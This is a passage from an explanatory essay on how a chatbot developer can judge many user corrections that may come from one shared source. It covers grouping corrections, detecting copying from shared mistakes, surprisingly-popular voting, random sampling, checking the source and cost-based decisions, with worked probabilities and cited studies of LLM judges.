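The simplest method is to sort corrections into groups that seem to share a source, and count groups instead of people. The developer first merges repeated corrections from the same account, then groups those that name or link to the same source. Unusual wording can reveal other shared sources, for example if many users repeat an odd phrase from a video. Timing can also reveal them. If an answer usually gets two corrections a day and gets 90 the day after a video appears, the video probably prompted nearly all of them.

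Suppose 40 users say the answer is B and their corrections form five groups. If each user is right 60% of the time and we ignore the users who said nothing, counting people gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. Counting groups gives 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If the model had a 5% chance of being wrong before the corrections, counting people makes an error practically certain, while counting groups raises the chance to only about 29%.

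The method needs corrections with enough detail to compare, and a correction like "that's wrong" has almost none. It can also miss a shared source. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) gives the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false report that spread across several web sources. Two users who read it on different sites would cite different pages and look independent.

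Independent users can also look connected. Ten people who each recalculate an average may all write "12.167" because that is the right answer. If an update on Monday makes the model's answer wrong, complaints from independent users will all start that day.

Even a record of where judgments came from may not explain which errors occur together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten language models that judged other models' answers, and found that together they provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Model family, prompt style and random training seed each failed to give a simple explanation of the errors the judges shared. A developer who grouped the judges by any of these would still have counted some errors several times.

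### How much should a group count?

A group of users who share a source should count once if they only repeated the source's claim, but should get more weight if some of them checked it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, compared several rules for weighing such groups. They used simulated reports rather than users' corrections so that they could calculate the right answer exactly.

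Each simulated case has a hidden answer and two unrelated sources, with three reports from each source. Any single report is right 65% of the time. Only the correlation between reports from the same source varies. At 0 they share only a label, and at 1 they always agree. For every combination of reports, Shao and colleagues calculated how confident a perfect reasoner would be and how far each rule's answer was from that. The table shows the square root of the average squared error, which is a typical error in percentage points.

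| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Count one majority vote per source | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Delete reports with identical text | 19 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Discount reports for overlap | 20 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

Counting every report works perfectly when the reports are independent, but it is the worst rule when they are copies. At the intermediate levels of dependence, 0.3 and 0.6, a majority vote within each source does best. Keeping only the earliest report does worse because, when a source's three reports split two to one, the earliest is sometimes in the minority. The overlap discount gives each report a weight of one fifth, so three identical copies together count as only three fifths of one original.

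Deleting identical text was unreliable because wording doesn't show whether reports depend on each other. When the reports were independent, the rule's typical error was 26 points if they were all phrased alike and zero if each was phrased differently. A developer who merges corrections only because they use the same words could discard independent evidence, or count one source several times when its wording varies.

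The table understates the danger of counting everyone, because it has only three reports per source. With a correlation of 0.3, three reports that agree are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and the same model implies that a thousand reports from one source would be worth at most about 1.8. Counting all thousand would therefore overstate the evidence far more than counting the group once would understate it.

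If both the groups and the correlation are known, no rule of thumb is needed. Shao and colleagues gave language models a full description of how the reports arose, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated the right probability almost every time. Telling them to count only each source's earliest report made them less accurate unless the reports were perfect copies. The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that tended to overcount, when the correlation was 0.6 or 1, but made it less accurate at 0 and 0.3.

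In a follow-up on 998 cases, the prompts described the dependence in words and left out some of the numbers. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, although both had matched it in all 998 when given the full description. Some other test conditions had also changed. A developer working with real corrections usually doesn't have the numbers either.

### Shared mistakes as signs of copying

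A teacher who finds the same strange mistake in two exams will suspect copying, but wouldn't if both had the same right answer. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) applies this idea to databases and websites that give conflicting information. It infers from the data which sources depend on one another and gives their votes less weight.

Shared mistakes can reveal copying, as a simple example shows. Suppose two users have answered many of the same questions. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the users are independent, they give the same wrong answer to a given question with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.004. If one copies the other 80% of the time, that probability is about 0.16.

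| The two users give | If independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16% | 40 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is slightly stronger evidence of copying than 20 shared right answers. Suppose the two users agree on six right answers and two wrong ones and differ on two questions. The combined likelihood ratio is about 190. If only 1% of pairs of users were connected in this way, the probability that these two are connected would rise to about 66%, and the developer could start counting them as less than two people.

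A shared mistake is strong evidence of a shared source only if the mistake is rare. If 90% of the people who get Australia's capital wrong say "Sydney", two independent users will often both say it. With the other figures unchanged, the ratio for a shared "Sydney" is only about 4.6. Difficult questions can also lead to shared errors without a shared source. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that all 32 of its language models were wrong on 38 items in one set of texts, where independent errors would be expected to produce far fewer than one such item. It points out that this clustering can occur because some items are harder than others, so it doesn't identify a particular source of error.

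This method also requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the developer is trying to find out. A program can start with the majority's answers, use them to estimate who copies whom, give the copiers less weight, and repeat. But if most users copied the same false claim, the program will start by treating that claim as true, and the copiers will look like people who agree because they are right.

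The larger obstacle is that most pools cover a single question. A user who has corrected the model only once has no record of past mistakes to compare with other users'. Even a user with a long history may have copied nothing until a video prompted this correction.

### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

When several people or models have answered many questions, a program can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing any of the right answers. It assumes each question has a right answer, estimates that answer from the responses, and rates each respondent by how well their responses match the estimates. It then uses the ratings to improve the estimates, and repeats these steps until the ratings stop changing much.

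Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, applied this method to nine small language models and 1,560 questions, with no user corrections. A simple majority vote was right 63.0% of the time. Weighting each model by its estimated reliability raised this to 72.3%, close to the 73.0% they got by weighting each model by its measured accuracy on questions with known answers.

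Weighting voters by their past accuracy doesn't by itself remove the errors they share, so Rozza and colleagues also tried to model shared errors. They let each question have a "lure", a wrong answer that several models might give. Adding the lure changed almost nothing when each model answered once, and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point when each answered eight times.

The models did share errors, however. Rozza and colleagues used the answer key to find cases where two models were both wrong. In those cases, the models gave the same wrong answer 42% to 44% of the time, 10 to 12 percentage points more than independent errors would produce. Models with different training lineages shared slightly more errors than related ones, which is another reason not to rely on visible origins when forming groups.

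Votes alone can't settle which corrections are right, because the program finds whatever hidden factor best explains the pattern of agreement and treats it as the truth. If most users copied one video, that factor may be the video's claim. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) notes that outputs can't test whether the hidden factor is the truth, and that comparing agents can reveal how their biases differ but not a bias they all share.

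When Rozza and colleagues gave one variant of their method only three models at a time, it failed on 58 of the 84 possible panels, with an average accuracy of about 16%. It failed because it estimated that all three models were usually wrong and so chose the answers with the least support among them.

### Reading the answer from the vote shares

A developer who knows exactly how users depend on a source can sometimes work out the right answer even when the majority is wrong. In the copying example, with a competence of 0.6 and a copying rate of 30%, a 58% majority for B means that B is false.

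This works only because the developer knows the copying rate. With other rates, each of the example's four possible vote shares can have the opposite meaning:

| Share who choose B | What it means if 30% copy | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | B is true and the source says B | B is false, and 53% copy a source that says B |
| 58% | B is false and the source says B | B is true, and 3% copy a source that says A |
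| 42% | B is true and the source says A | B is false, and 3% copy a source that says B |
| 28% | B is false and the source says A | B is true, and 53% copy a source that says A |

If the developer considers every copying rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and the source is also right 60% of the time, a 58% vote for B is no evidence either way, because the two explanations in the table are equally probable. The same is true of any other share between 40% and 60%.

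A 72% vote still favors B, but it is only 2.25 times as likely when B is true as when B is false. A share that high requires a source that says B, and the source is 1.5 times as likely to say B when B is true. With such a source, the share for B lies between 60% and 100% if B is true and between 40% and 100% if it is false, so any particular result above 60% is another 1.5 times as likely when B is true. The two factors multiply to 2.25, which raises the chance that the model is wrong from 5% to about 11%, even if a million people voted.

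Finding out what the source says helps, but not enough. If it says B and users' competence is exactly 0.6, at least 60% of them should choose B when B is true, so a 58% vote for B would still show that B is false. But if their competence could be 0.55, B could be true and a copying rate of about 7% would also produce a 58% vote. The method requires knowing both competence and the copying rate precisely, and a developer seldom knows either that well.

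### Asking users what others will say

Users may know things about one another that the developer doesn't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. They then choose the answer "that is more popular than people predict". This *surprisingly popular* method can work with only one question.

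The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to PsyPost, almost everyone expected others to say yes, but significantly fewer people did than expected. That made "no" the surprisingly popular answer, although it wasn't the most popular one.

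For example, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would if it weren't. People disagree about whether it is, so their predictions of the yes share fall between 65% and 90%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual share will be 65%, which is below the average prediction, and if it is, the share will be 90%, which is above it. Most people would vote yes in both cases, but comparing the actual share with the average prediction gives the right answer each time.

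MIT News reports that Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, and 24.2% and 22.2% fewer than two methods that take people's confidence into account.

The method can correct for a shared source if users know about it. In the copying example, suppose a video persuaded some users of B and everyone knows how many. They know that B will get 72% of the vote if it is true and 58% if it is false, so their predictions will lie between these figures. If the actual share is 58%, it will be below the average prediction, and the method will correctly reject B. The developer doesn't need to know the copying rate, because the users' predictions already reflect it.

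But suppose the users don't realize that others have seen the video, and each treats their own verdict as an independent judgment that is right 60% of the time. Someone who chose B would expect about 52% of people to agree (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and someone who chose A would expect about 48% to choose B. The average prediction for B is about 50%, but its actual share is 58%. Because B is more popular than predicted, the method wrongly chooses it. The experiments on correlation neglect suggest that people often overlook shared sources, so this could happen regularly.

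*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) uses people's predictions of each other's answers to adjust numerical estimates. Suppose everyone has seen a published figure of 100 and also has some private information, which points to 130 on average. If people weight the two equally, their average estimate is 115. When they predict others' estimates, they know that the others have seen the published figure, but they have to guess what the others' private information suggests. Each person's best guess of that is their own estimate, so the average prediction is halfway between 100 and 115, or 107.5.

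The predictions are closer to the published figure than the estimates are, and the gap of 7.5 between predictions and estimates shows how strongly that figure has influenced everyone. Moving the average estimate away from the predictions by the same amount gives 122.5. Someone who knew that people weighted the two kinds of information equally could recover the 130, and then count the published figure only once.

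Feedback buttons don't collect predictions, so a developer would have to ask for them separately. A method called *inverse surprising popularity* is meant to avoid that step by calculating the expected votes from past patterns of agreement. In tests by Rozza and colleagues, it was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote and 75.0% for the best single model.

### Asking people who haven't complained

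A developer can also ignore the corrections at first and put the question to a random sample of all users who might ask it, not just those who objected. These users should answer without seeing the model's answer or the corrections. It also helps to ask them where they learned their answer.

Suppose a million users received the answer A. A video claiming that the answer is B reached 2,000 of them, and half of those objected, so almost all of the roughly 1,000 corrections in the pool share one source. A random sample of 100 users, asked to choose between A and B, would probably include nobody who had seen the video. If the sampled users' errors are independent and each user has a competence of 0.6, a 60 to 40 vote supports the winning answer with a likelihood ratio of about 3,300. Such a vote for A would therefore be strong evidence that the thousand objectors are wrong.

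Sampling works here because the video reached few people. It wouldn't help if the mistake came from a textbook that everyone used at school, or was one that people make naturally, since people in the sample would be as likely to be wrong as the objectors. On a specialized question, most of the sample may guess. The developer could ask randomly chosen specialists instead, though they may all have learned from the same textbook.

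Checking a random sample of answers can also reveal errors that all users overlook. Nobody corrects these errors, so no analysis of the corrections will reveal them. *Multi-Agent Screening* makes a similar point about AI agents that search for relevant items. Without assumptions about the agents, comparing their lists can't show how many relevant items they all missed, so someone has to check a random sample of the items that none of them chose.

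For a chatbot, this means checking some answers that nobody has disputed. If experts examine 300 of these and find nine errors, about 3% of undisputed answers are wrong. With a similar check of disputed answers, the developer could work out how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. The earlier calculations used assumed values for those rates.

### Checking the source

Once the developer has found the source that the corrections share, it is often best to check the source itself. If the video cites an official document, someone can read that document, and if it cites nothing, they can look for an independent reference.

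Suppose the source is right 60% of the time, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the reference is right 99% of the time whichever answer is true. If the reference supports B, it alone raises the chance that the model is wrong from 5% to about 84%. Including the source raises it to about 89%, whether 10 or 1,000 users blindly repeated the claim.

If the reference supports A instead, the chance that the model is wrong falls to about 0.1%, even with a thousand corrections. The developer can then dismiss the corrections as a group instead of considering each one.

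Checking a shared source can also fail. The source may have disappeared, or it may cite an article that took the claim from it. Such an article, like the newspapers that repeated the "Brazilian aardvark", appears to confirm the claim but adds no evidence. A reviewer who asks a language model to check the claim may get the same mistake the first model made. If some users tested the claim themselves, for example by running the model's code, their results could still matter after the developer has dismissed the source.

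### Changing the answer or investigating it

Suppose the developer has traced a thousand corrections to one source that is right 60% of the time, and all the users copied it blindly. The likelihood ratio is still 1.5, so the chance that the model is wrong rises from 5% to only about 7%. Replacing the model's answer with B would therefore probably introduce an error.

But 7% may be enough to justify a reliable check that costs $20 if, for example, each wrong answer does one cent's worth of harm and the model will give this answer a million times.

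| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer | about $730 |
| Change it to B | about $9,270 |
| Check it, then give the right answer | $20 |

The check is clearly the best choice, and it would have been worthwhile before anyone complained, because even at the original 5%, keeping the answer would have an expected cost of $500. With these figures, a check is worth its cost at 5% if the model will give the answer more than 40,000 times, and at 7% if it will do so more than about 27,000 times. The corrections change the decision only if the expected number of times is between those two figures.

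A developer can't check every answer but can use the corrections to help decide which to check first. Here, they should raise the answer's priority by a factor of about 1.5, as much as if 50% more people were going to receive it. A developer who counted the thousand corrections as independent would put the answer at the top of the list.

How serious each kind of mistake is can matter more than the correlation between votes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied how many members of a panel should have to approve something before it is accepted. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Choosing a threshold based on the seriousness of each kind of mistake, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to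 52.50. Also accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77, so about four fifths of the improvement came without modeling correlation.

The same applies to corrections. If keeping a wrong answer is as bad as replacing a right one, the developer should switch to B only when B is more than 50% likely. But suppose the question is about the safe dose of a medicine, the model has given the higher of two figures, and keeping that figure if it is wrong would do 15 times as much harm as replacing it if it is right. The developer should then replace it once the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 16, or about 6%. A thousand copied corrections are enough to raise the chance above that threshold, and the developer could have the model give the lower figure until someone has checked.
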